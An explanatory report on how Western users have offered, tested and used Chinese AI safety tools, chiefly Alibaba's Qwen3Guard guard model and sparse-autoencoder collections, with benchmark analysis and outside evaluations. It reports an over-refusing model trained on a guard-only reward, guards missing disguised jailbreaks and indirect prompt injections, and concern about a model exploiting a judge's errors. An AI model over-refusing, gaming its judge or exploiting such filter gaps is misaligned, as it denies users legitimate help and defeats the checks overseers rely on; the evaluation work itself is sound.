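# Western reception of Chinese guard models and interpretability releases

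## What are these tools, and what counts as adopting one?

Guard models and sparse autoencoders are two kinds of software that developers and researchers use alongside a language model, the sort of AI system behind ChatGPT. A guard model is itself a language model, trained to label a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts a language model's internal activity into a form people can inspect. Between February 2024 and April 2026, two Chinese universities and the technology company Alibaba released four sets of such tools as open weights, meaning model files that anyone may download and run. American companies also give away both kinds, including the guard models Llama Guard (from Meta) and ShieldGemma (from Google) and the SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope, so a Western user who picks a Chinese tool could usually have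 chosen an American one. "Western" means based in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand.

The first of these tools came in February 2024 from a group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that checks chatbot responses in Chinese and English, applies extra rules if a developer writes some, and explains each verdict. In October 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The team wanted to save other researchers from repeating the work and hoped the set would become a "common language" for the field.

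The other two releases come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the open-weight Qwen models. Qwen (2025) introduced Qwen3Guard, its first guard model, on 23 September 2025, in three sizes and with support for 119 languages and dialects. Qwen-Scope followed in April 2026. Alibaba Cloud announced it as 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen models and presented it as a tool for improving those models as well as interpreting them.

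### What a guard model does

In an example from Qwen's launch post for Qwen3Guard, the guard model labels the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" as "unsafe" and puts it in the category "violent". When the same prompt comes with a response in which the assistant declines to help, the model returns "safe", no category, and a note that the response is a refusal. The second label applies only to the response, so a harmless answer to a harmful question is rated safe. The guard model only returns these results, and the software around it can then stop the conversation, show a stock message or just keep a log.

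In a chatbot, the guard usually labels the user's prompt first, and the software halts or continues the conversation based on that label. The guard then checks the response. Most open guard models need the complete response before they can label it, which is awkward for chatbots because they show text as they produce it. One version of Qwen3Guard instead labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, so the software can cut off a response partway through. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", for text that some services would allow and others would not. Strict mode counts this text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

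Guard models are also used outside live chat. Developers run them over training data to remove harmful examples, or use their classifications as a reward signal when training another model. Researchers use them as safety judges, to score whether the responses they are studying are harmful. A guard model needs only text, so it can work with any chatbot. A company could filter an American model's traffic with Qwen3Guard and use no other Chinese software.

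### How to score one

Suppose a tester gives a guard model 100 prompts, 20 of them harmful and 80 harmless. The guard flags 24 prompts: 16 harmful ones and 8 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 0.80}{0.667 + 0.80} \approx 0.727$$

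Papers usually report F1 out of 100, so this guard scores 72.7. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard that flagged all 100 prompts would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, and an F1 of 33.3. Accuracy is a more lenient measure, since a guard that flagged nothing would be right 80% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. For a company with mostly innocent customers, this can matter more than F1, because F1 depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same guard, with its 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, would catch 80 of the 100 harmful prompts in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 7% and F1 to about 14.

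An F1 score also depends on which label it is computed for. Unless a paper specifies otherwise, F1 is for the harmful items, but Zhang and colleagues computed it separately for safe and unsafe responses. In their pilot study of about 1,800 responses, OpenAI's moderation service scored 62.7 on the safe ones and 9.2 on the unsafe ones, so either score alone would be misleading.

### What a sparse autoencoder is for

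At each point in a text, a language model holds its working state as lists of numbers, each 4,096 long in Llama-3.1-8B. A single number seldom matches an idea that people could name. The usual explanation, which He and colleagues adopt, is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE rewrites the list as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activity and often matches something recognisable, such as a topic, a tone or a language.

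In one example from the technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Qwen model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its response. The Qwen team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they were active on the faulty text and found one for the Chinese language near the top. When they suppressed that feature during generation, the stray Chinese disappeared and the English response stayed intact. The developers picked this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works. It does show why people want SAEs: to find the part of a model's activity behind a behaviour and turn it up or down.

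Unlike a guard model, an SAE works only with its base model, the general model on which the developers trained it. (A guard model's base model is the general model from which they trained the guard.) Each SAE in these collections fits one position in one model. Llama Scope is therefore a Chinese tool for studying an American model. Qwen-Scope is of little use to anyone who does not study Qwen, so a Western researcher may pass over it simply because their project doesn't involve Qwen.

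### Four levels of uptake

Adopting a tool can mean anything from listing it in a catalogue to using it to filter millions of customer messages, so this report separates four levels. People *offer* a tool when they list or host it for others. Researchers *test* it when they include it in a study as a baseline, an existing model to compare a new one against. They *rely on* it when they use it as a safety judge or research instrument, or build something new on it. A company *deploys* it when it runs the tool in a live product. The levels need not come in order, since a company can deploy a tool that no outside paper has tested.

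Catalogues and code libraries are the evidence for offers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has pages for *Llama Scope*, credited to Fudan's OpenMOSS team, and *Qwen Scope*, credited to Alibaba. As of June 2026 the Qwen Scope page offered less than the Llama Scope page, because visitors could browse features but had to ask the site's staff to let them run the model on their own text. For guard models, Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the maker of the Firefox browser, supports Alibaba's token-by-token guard in one of its code libraries and documents it on a page titled *Qwen3Guard-Stream*. Writing and maintaining that code is a real if modest commitment, but it doesn't show whether the library's users ever switch the guard on.

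Evidence of testing comes from papers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs from Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope on Wikipedia text, measuring how much of the base model's activity each one failed to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the three collections, but in a table of specifications such as training data and model coverage. Such a table shows awareness of a tool, but can be compiled without running it. Either kind of paper counts towards Western uptake only if its authors work at Western institutions.

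Reliance on a tool shows up in the methods sections of papers and in public code, where a script has to include the name of the model it loads. Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for downloading open models, also lets people who publish a modified model tag the model it was based on. Researchers can use these tags to find what others have built on a tool, as long as the publishers filled them in.

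Deployment is the hardest level to document, because the evidence normally has to come from the company using the tool. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such evidence for an American tool. HubSpot, a US maker of sales and marketing software, has disclosed that its Breeze agents use Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools, as a protection layer. Qwen has similarly stated that Qwen3Guard's technology powers Alibaba Cloud's commercial AI Guardrails service. This documents a deployment, but by the guard's own developer, and it doesn't show whether the service has Western customers.

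### Why download counts settle little

Hugging Face shows a download figure on each model's page. According to its *Models Download Stats*, this figure counts every web request for certain files, typically a small configuration file, including requests that retrieve only information about the file and not the file itself. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user, so they don't show how many people use a model. One engineer whose test script fetches a model every night can account for hundreds of downloads a year.

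The public download count also doesn't show where users are. Hugging Face records the country of each request, but it exports those logs only to the publisher, as an add-on to its top business plan. Alibaba may therefore be able to find out how many requests for Qwen3Guard come from Germany, but outsiders cannot. Even the logs probably give the wrong location for some users, since a request from a rented server is likely to be recorded under the data centre's location.

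Automated software pipelines, bots and repeated pulls inflate the download count, especially for small models, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses open models. The smallest Qwen3Guard, at 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), is very small by current standards. Other practices lower the count. A company may download a model once and serve it from its own machines for years, cloud providers keep their own copies, and some users download Chinese models from ModelScope, a rival site. Third parties also publish converted copies. QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard Gen 0.6B GGUF*, for instance, is compressed for ordinary computers, and its downloads are not added to Alibaba's count.

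Lambert and Brand found that Hugging Face downloads correlate strongly with all the other usage data they could obtain, such as the volume of text that open models process through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. But this correlation may not hold for guard models, which are small classifiers. Lambert and Brand studied about 1,500 mainstream language models, chosen partly because small classifiers can dominate download counts. They also assign each download to the country of the model's developer, so their totals for "Chinese models" measure worldwide popularity and can't show how many users are Western. In its advice to researchers, Hugging Face calls download counts "useful but imperfect" and less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. A steep rise in downloads of Qwen3Guard would be decent evidence of growing interest, but it wouldn't show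 whether that interest was in the West.

### Why silence settles little either

Companies rarely name the filters they use, so a Western company could run a Chinese guard model without announcing it. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement, most of them from US companies. They found no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30, and no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some of the undocumented products surely have filters, but outsiders can't tell who made them.

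Companies may have a further reason not to disclose a component when it is Chinese. In March 2026 the US company Cursor launched a programming model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) that a Cursor co-founder later called the omission "a miss". The Decoder credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery, while VentureBeat, in *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, credits an outside developer who intercepted the product's traffic and saw Kimi's name in it. Cursor had blocked that kind of interception for its previous model but neglected to do so for Composer 2. A guard model would probably be harder to detect, because it can run entirely on the company's own servers and the user sees only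 a refusal.

Catalogues, papers and open code are published for others to find, so if a thorough search of them turns up no Western use of a tool, that is fair evidence that such use is rare. If a search finds no use in live products, the tool could still be used a good deal there, or not at all.

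## How does Qwen3Guard work, and how good did its makers find it?

Qwen3Guard has two variants, Gen and Stream. Gen is an ordinary language model that reads a finished prompt or response and writes out a verdict. Stream labels each token of a response as another model generates it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen recommends Gen for labelling and filtering datasets and for supplying rewards during training, and Stream for live conversations. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), the Qwen team members who built the guard, explain its design and report their own test results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

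Gen is built from Qwen3, Alibaba's general-purpose chat model. Each time Gen runs, the software gives it the conversation along with the same instructions on what to assess, what each label means and how to lay out the verdict. Gen replies with separate lines for the label, the category of harm and, for responses, whether the model refused. Qwen describes this format on the model's download page. There are eight categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics". Prompts have a ninth, jailbreak, for attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

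### How Qwen made the training data

To train Gen for this task, the team assembled more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses from people and language models. They broke their safety policy into narrow topics, collected a few seed prompts for each and had language models write more like them. To keep the prompts varied, they gave the models keywords to include, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. They also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Without these pairs, a guard could learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

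Harmful responses are harder to collect because chat models usually refuse to write them. The team got them from base models without safety training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. The team also collected the "thinking" text that reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 write before they answer, since a guard may have to check that too.

Several Qwen models then voted on the label of each unlabelled example. The voted safety labels agreed well with a small set of human labels, with an F1 above 90. But Gen learned much of what counts as harmful from other Qwen models, and voting can't correct errors that they all share.

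Lastly, the team used Alibaba's Qwen-MT model to translate the examples into 15 more languages, and checked the translations with software and by reviewing samples by hand. Chinese makes up 27% of the finished data, English 22% and Korean 10%. All languages outside the 13 largest together make up less than 6%. For most of the 119 advertised languages and dialects, the guard must therefore rely on Qwen3's existing ability in the language.

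### Where the "controversial" label comes from

Few examples in the data carried the middle label, so the team needed a way to find more. They had noticed that a guard's tolerance depends on its training mix. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the guard began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. They turned this into a procedure:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
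2. Train two guards on half A, one with a mix that makes it strict and one with a mix that makes it loose.
3. Have both guards label half B. If they agree on an example, it gets that label. If they disagree, it becomes "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that guards trained on B label A.

Training on one half and labelling the other keeps the guards from repeating labels they have memorised. (The technical report has a slip here. It describes the strict guard as the one with extra safe examples, although the team had just found that extra safe examples make a guard looser.)

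"Controversial" therefore marks texts near the point where a guard model's verdict flips when its training mix changes, rather than texts that people or countries' laws disagree about. This is a reasonable proxy for "some services would allow this", but a particular company's borderline cases may be different.

The last step, called label distillation, cleaned up the labels. The team split the data in two again and trained models on one half to correct the labels in the other, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This raised the 4B model's average F1 by half a point to about one point, depending on the mode and on whether it was classifying prompts or responses.

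### Results on the makers' benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues compared Gen with five families of guard models: Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Nvidia's NemoGuard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from academic researchers. The PolyGuard version they tested is built on an earlier Qwen model. The table gives average F1 scores. The first row is the average Qwen reports for the 8B model, and the next two are averages of the scores Zhao and colleagues list for each mode.

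| Guard model | English prompts | English responses | Chinese prompts | Chinese responses | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, as reported | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 |
| The same, strict mode only | 86.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| The same, loose mode only | 86.3 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 85.3 | 48.8 | 77.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
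| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 63.0 | 42.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 65.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

Qwen3Guard's most solid result is on English responses, where it beats every rival in either mode. Even the smallest version, the 0.6B model, does so, averaging 81.6 in strict mode and 81.1 in loose mode against 79.9 for WildGuard, which has more than ten times as many parameters. One of the seven English response sets is Qwen's own, made up of manually labelled reasoning text. Without that set, the 8B model still leads in either mode, with 83.6 (strict) and 82.3 (loose) against WildGuard's 81.4, but the 0.6B model scores slightly lower than WildGuard, with 81.3 and 80.8.

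Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese comes partly from one test set, Qwen's in-house collection of politically sensitive text, on which no rival scored above 50. Without that set, the 8B model averages 78.0 (strict) or 81.8 (loose) on Chinese prompts, against 78.5 for PolyGuard. It still leads clearly on Chinese responses, with 84.3 or 85.2 against 76.1 for WildGuard.

The multilingual prompts come from RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 40 languages. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard scores about four points higher than PolyGuard on average, although NemoGuard and WildGuard do better on the English part. In loose mode, its score falls to 48.8.

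### The problem with the reported average

The 90.0 for English prompts is higher than the 8B model scored in either mode, because for each benchmark Zhao and colleagues counted whichever mode did better:

| English prompt benchmark | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
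| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **90.0** | **87.0** |

Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard when either mode is used throughout. Strict mode scores higher than loose mode on five of the seven benchmarks, so the whole gain from 86.2 to 90.0 comes from switching to loose mode on the other two. Zhao and colleagues disclose the switching in the notes to their tables, but not in the caption of the summary chart on their first page.

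Qwen3Guard's makers gave it two modes because benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis counts borderline prompts as harmful, while OpenAI's set labels many of them safe. WildGuard, which has only one setting, suits Aegis but flags too much on OpenAI's set. Zhao and colleagues suspect a difference of philosophy, with some benchmarks allowing a borderline prompt because the response may still be safe and others treating the prompt itself as something to block. Switching modes lets a guard suit both kinds of benchmark, which is impossible with one fixed boundary.

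This is a good argument for the switch but a weaker one for the average, because the team chose the mode for each benchmark by looking at the scores and gave each rival only one setting. Some rivals can be adjusted too. Zhao and colleagues mention that ShieldGemma's developers deal with differing policies by moving the model's decision threshold. If the team had picked the best threshold for each benchmark, ShieldGemma's average would probably have risen as well.

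The team also trained a 4B model without the middle label, which shows what the label adds. That model averages 85.8 on the English prompt benchmarks. The model with the label, before distillation, averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. So on prompts, the label lets users choose between two settings but doesn't improve the average score in either. On responses, strict mode scored about a point higher than the model without the label.

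Later papers have treated the modes differently. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard from another Alibaba team, AAIG, lists them separately. Across ten prompt benchmarks, the 8B Qwen3Guard averages 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict, again slightly below PolyGuard's 79.4. Across seven response benchmarks, it averages 82.6 in loose mode and 83.6 in strict, above the 81.8 of the best guard from outside Alibaba. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) plots the average of the two modes, which is closer to what a user can expect from one setting.

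### Choosing one mode

The 90.0 isn't relevant to a company with one policy, because no single setting achieved it. The makers' own results give little reason to prefer Qwen3Guard to PolyGuard or WildGuard for classifying English prompts, but they do give reason to prefer it for classifying responses, whichever mode the company picks.

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial texts, so it can never catch fewer harmful items. When its F1 is lower, it must be raising more false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its F1 was 14 points lower. Loose mode may therefore suit a general chatbot with mostly innocent users better, at least on prompts.

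Loose mode is riskier where users attack the system. On AAIG's three sets of jailbreak prompts, the 8B model averages 93.7 in strict mode and 78.6 in loose. Loose mode also seems weak on toxic language, judging by the RTP-LX result. Qwen3Guard probably labels much of the abusive language in RTP-LX as controversial, which loose mode lets through. This weakness doesn't extend to every multilingual test. On PolyGuard's multilingual prompts, AAIG found that loose mode scored 82.6, close to strict mode's 86.6.

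A company can score both modes by running Gen once over a labelled sample of its own traffic, because the modes are two ways of interpreting the same verdict. It could also use strict mode for prompts and loose mode for responses, or the reverse.

Settings beyond these two take more work. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on another guard system, criticises Qwen3Guard for lacking a threshold that users can tune, since the switch controls only the controversial label. A developer can get around this by calculating a score from the probabilities that Gen assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Ding, Li and colleagues did this in *FlexGuard* (2026), tuning a separate threshold for each of three definitions of harm. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still dropped by 19.2% between the strictest definition and the loosest. Some of that drop occurs because harmful items make up half of their test under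 the strictest definition but only a quarter under the loosest, and F1 tends to fall as harmful items become rarer. Even so, the same guard may perform less well after a company relaxes its policy.

### How Stream labels a response as it appears

Stream uses two small classifiers, called heads, instead of writing a verdict. The team attached them to the final layer of a Qwen3 model. One head labels the user's prompt once, at its last token, and the other labels every token of the response. Each head gives probabilities for the three safety levels and for the categories of harm.

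To train the response head, the team needed to know at which token a harmful response becomes harmful, but ordinary labels cover only the response as a whole. To find that token automatically, they cut the response off at each token, had several language models continue it in different ways, and used Gen to label the results. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were labelled unsafe or controversial.

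This test alone can flag a token too early, because some models continue an innocent opening with harmful text. So a large Qwen model also judged the cut-off text without guessing what might follow. The first token that failed both checks, and every token after it, received the label of the whole response.

The team had Stream flag a response only after two suspect tokens in a row, so that a single odd token wouldn't end a conversation. Stream also needs its input in Qwen3's tokens, so Qwen advises pairing it with models that divide text the same way. With any other model, the developer's software has to convert the text as it arrives.

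### Stream's accuracy and speed

Zhao and colleagues report that streaming lowers F1 by around two points on average. For the 8B model, the average falls from 90.0 to 88.3 on English prompts, from 83.9 to 81.1 on English responses and from 85.0 to 82.7 on multilingual prompts. These figures again use the better mode for each benchmark. In strict mode alone, Stream averages 86.7 on English prompts, slightly more than Gen's 86.2, which makes sense because Stream has the complete prompt when it labels it. The 0.6B model loses much more on multilingual prompts, where its score falls from 74.8 to 64.4, so a company with users in many languages would do better with a larger version.

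To measure how quickly Stream reacts, the team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 responses. In about 86% of them, Stream's first flag fell in that sentence. Responses that include a model's thinking text are harder, since that text is long and informal. Stream detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such responses. Both figures cover only harmful responses, so they don't show how often Stream would interrupt a harmless one.

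Gen can also monitor a response in progress if the software resubmits the text every few tokens, but the work piles up. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with chunks of 32 tokens. A response of 320 tokens has ten chunks, and resubmitting the growing text each time means processing

$$32 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 1{,}760$$

tokens, not counting the instructions. Stream processes each of the 320 tokens once. In the simulation, Stream's running time grew roughly in line with the length of the response, while Gen's grew much faster.

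The team also tried Stream inside CARE, a method that deletes a flagged passage and has the model try again, here up to five times. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with WildGuard as one of the safety judges. When the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, the share of responses that WildGuard rated safe rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. The method added an average delay equal to the time the model takes to write 70 tokens.

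### Qwen3Guard as a training signal

Zhao and colleagues also tried using the 4B Gen model to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. It scored responses from Qwen3-4B, which they then adjusted towards the responses that scored well. Their prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised. They kept only prompts to which Qwen3-4B had given both safe and unsafe responses in eight attempts, since the others would have taught it little.

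They compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Gen labelled both the thinking text and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a second model that scores helpfulness. With $h$ as the helpfulness score, it was

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the thinking or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

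An unsafe answer could thus never earn more than −10 or a refusal more than −5, so the best strategy was to be helpful without causing harm. For the final test the team used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They avoided Qwen3Guard as the safety judge, because the model might have learned to exploit its mistakes. The table gives the results for direct answers, in per cent:

| Model | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
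|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| After guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| After hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

The guard-only reward produced a model that is safe because it refuses nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. The model trained with the hybrid reward refuses less often than it did before training, and usually responds to a harmful request by safely answering part of it. In the technical report's example, a user asks how to stage a relative's fatal fall, supposedly for a thriller. The retrained model gives advice on motive and suspense and leaves out the method.

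The hybrid model's measured safety depends on which model judges it. WildGuard rated 98% of its responses safe, while Qwen3-235B rated about one in seven unsafe. Neither judge is Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3-235B is closely related to one of the models whose votes determined Qwen3Guard's training labels, so WildGuard is more independent. Both judges' ratings show a large improvement over the original model.

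When the model writes out its reasoning first, the hybrid version scores lower than the original on two tests of other abilities: 51.2, down from 55.9, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 63.5, down from 65.6, on a mathematics contest. But its win rate on Arena-Hard, which compares the quality of responses to general requests, rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

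## How have outside researchers tested and used Qwen3Guard?

In November 2025, two months after Qwen3Guard came out, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared it with nine American guard models. Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran each guard once on 1,445 English prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled the most prompts correctly, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0%. None of the other seven got above 63%.

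The test used 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks that other researchers had collected, and nearly all the harmless ones came from ordinary conversations. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. The 8B version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the harmless prompts but caught just 21.8% of the harmful ones.

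### The drop on new prompts

Young took 1,300 prompts from published datasets and added 145 new ones, many of which disguise a harmful request as routine business or research. Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, the largest drop Young reports for any guard. An older IBM model, Granite Guardian 3.2, had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that people should choose guards mainly by how well they handle unfamiliar prompts.

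These drops aren't quite comparable, because the two sets have different mixes. About 62% of the published prompts are harmful, against 93% of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything earns credit for each harmless prompt, and the new set has only ten of those. Young's totals make it possible to work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each guard caught (all figures in per cent):

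| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts. (The calculation also assumes 500 harmless prompts in the published set. Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545, and the totals fit only if 100 harmless prompts on that list went unused.)

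Llama Guard's 26-point drop disappears under this correction, since it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Qwen3Guard still drops, from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three.

One possible cause is that Qwen3Guard's training data contained the published prompts or close copies of them. A guard trained on a benchmark's prompts can recognise them without having learned what makes them harmful, so it scores well on them and badly on new ones. Young suspects this but says the results can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the new prompts are harder, as WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also scored much lower on them. To separate the two causes, a tester would need new prompts of the same kind as the old ones.

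Some of the labels are debatable as well. Young counts one prompt as attempted deception because the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Nothing in the text shows whether the person is lying, so a guard that allows the prompt hasn't clearly failed. There are only 145 new prompts, and Young puts the margin of error at about eight points, so the guards' ranking on that set is uncertain, but Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be chance.

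Young also put the prompts in seven instruction formats, most of them designed for other guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard's failures therefore come from the content of the prompts, not the instruction format. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but it isn't an obvious replacement. It caught only about half the harmful prompts in either set, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of labelling it.

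### Tests on other kinds of text

Qwen3Guard did worse in a test by three Microsoft researchers in the United States. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran the 8B model on 13 public datasets and gave each dataset equal weight. The model was right 68% of the time, missing 46% of the harmful items and wrongly flagging 7% of the harmless ones.

Only three of the 13 datasets consist of plainly harmful requests or jailbreaks. Four consist of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other document for an AI system to read. An instruction to forward a file may look innocent on its own and doesn't fit any of Qwen3Guard's categories of harm. The two American guards in the test had the same trouble. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B was right 69% of the time and missed 49% of the harmful items, and a small Granite Guardian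 model was right 58% of the time and missed 59%. A company that wants to protect an AI agent from hidden instructions would need a different tool from any of these guards.

The Microsoft team wanted to estimate how often a guard is wrong when privacy rules stop staff from reading users' messages to check its verdicts. It used the three guards as stand-ins for commercial ones and asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to predict whether each verdict was correct. For Qwen3Guard, the best set-up's predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for assuming that the guard was always right.

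Reasoning text is another weak spot. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on prompts, on the reasoning that models write before answering, and on final responses, in English and Chinese. They work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, both in Saudi Arabia, so their test is neither Western nor Chinese. These are the F1 scores for seven of the guards:

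| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron guard 8B | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Qwen3Guard ranks near the top on prompts and final responses. But it scores lower on reasoning than PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard (from another Alibaba team) and the guards from OpenAI and Nvidia, even though its training data included reasoning text.

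Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, voted on the labels in this test. The scores measure agreement with these models' harm labels, which could favour a Chinese guard. Even so, PolyGuard scored higher than Qwen3Guard on all three kinds of text.

Qwen3Guard's best independent result is in Arabic. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tests several Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. To choose a guard to score the responses, the researchers first compared three candidates against human labels. Two people labelled each of 1,440 responses as safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode agreed with the final labels 84.7% of the time, close to the 85.8% agreement between the first two labellers. Llama Guard 4 agreed 65.3% of the time and PolyGuard 59.0%.

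The gap is mostly in recall. Qwen3Guard caught 83% of the unsafe responses about violent crime, while Llama Guard 4 caught 20% and PolyGuard 8%. The published figures imply that, in strict mode, Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless responses in two categories, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. For child sexual exploitation, labeling every response safe would have been slightly more accurate than using Qwen3Guard.

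The sample limits how far these figures apply to other uses. The team chose it so that about half the responses had been flagged by at least one guard, a far higher share than in normal traffic. Nearly all the responses were also in standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt used, so the check is a weak test of how well the guards handle dialects.

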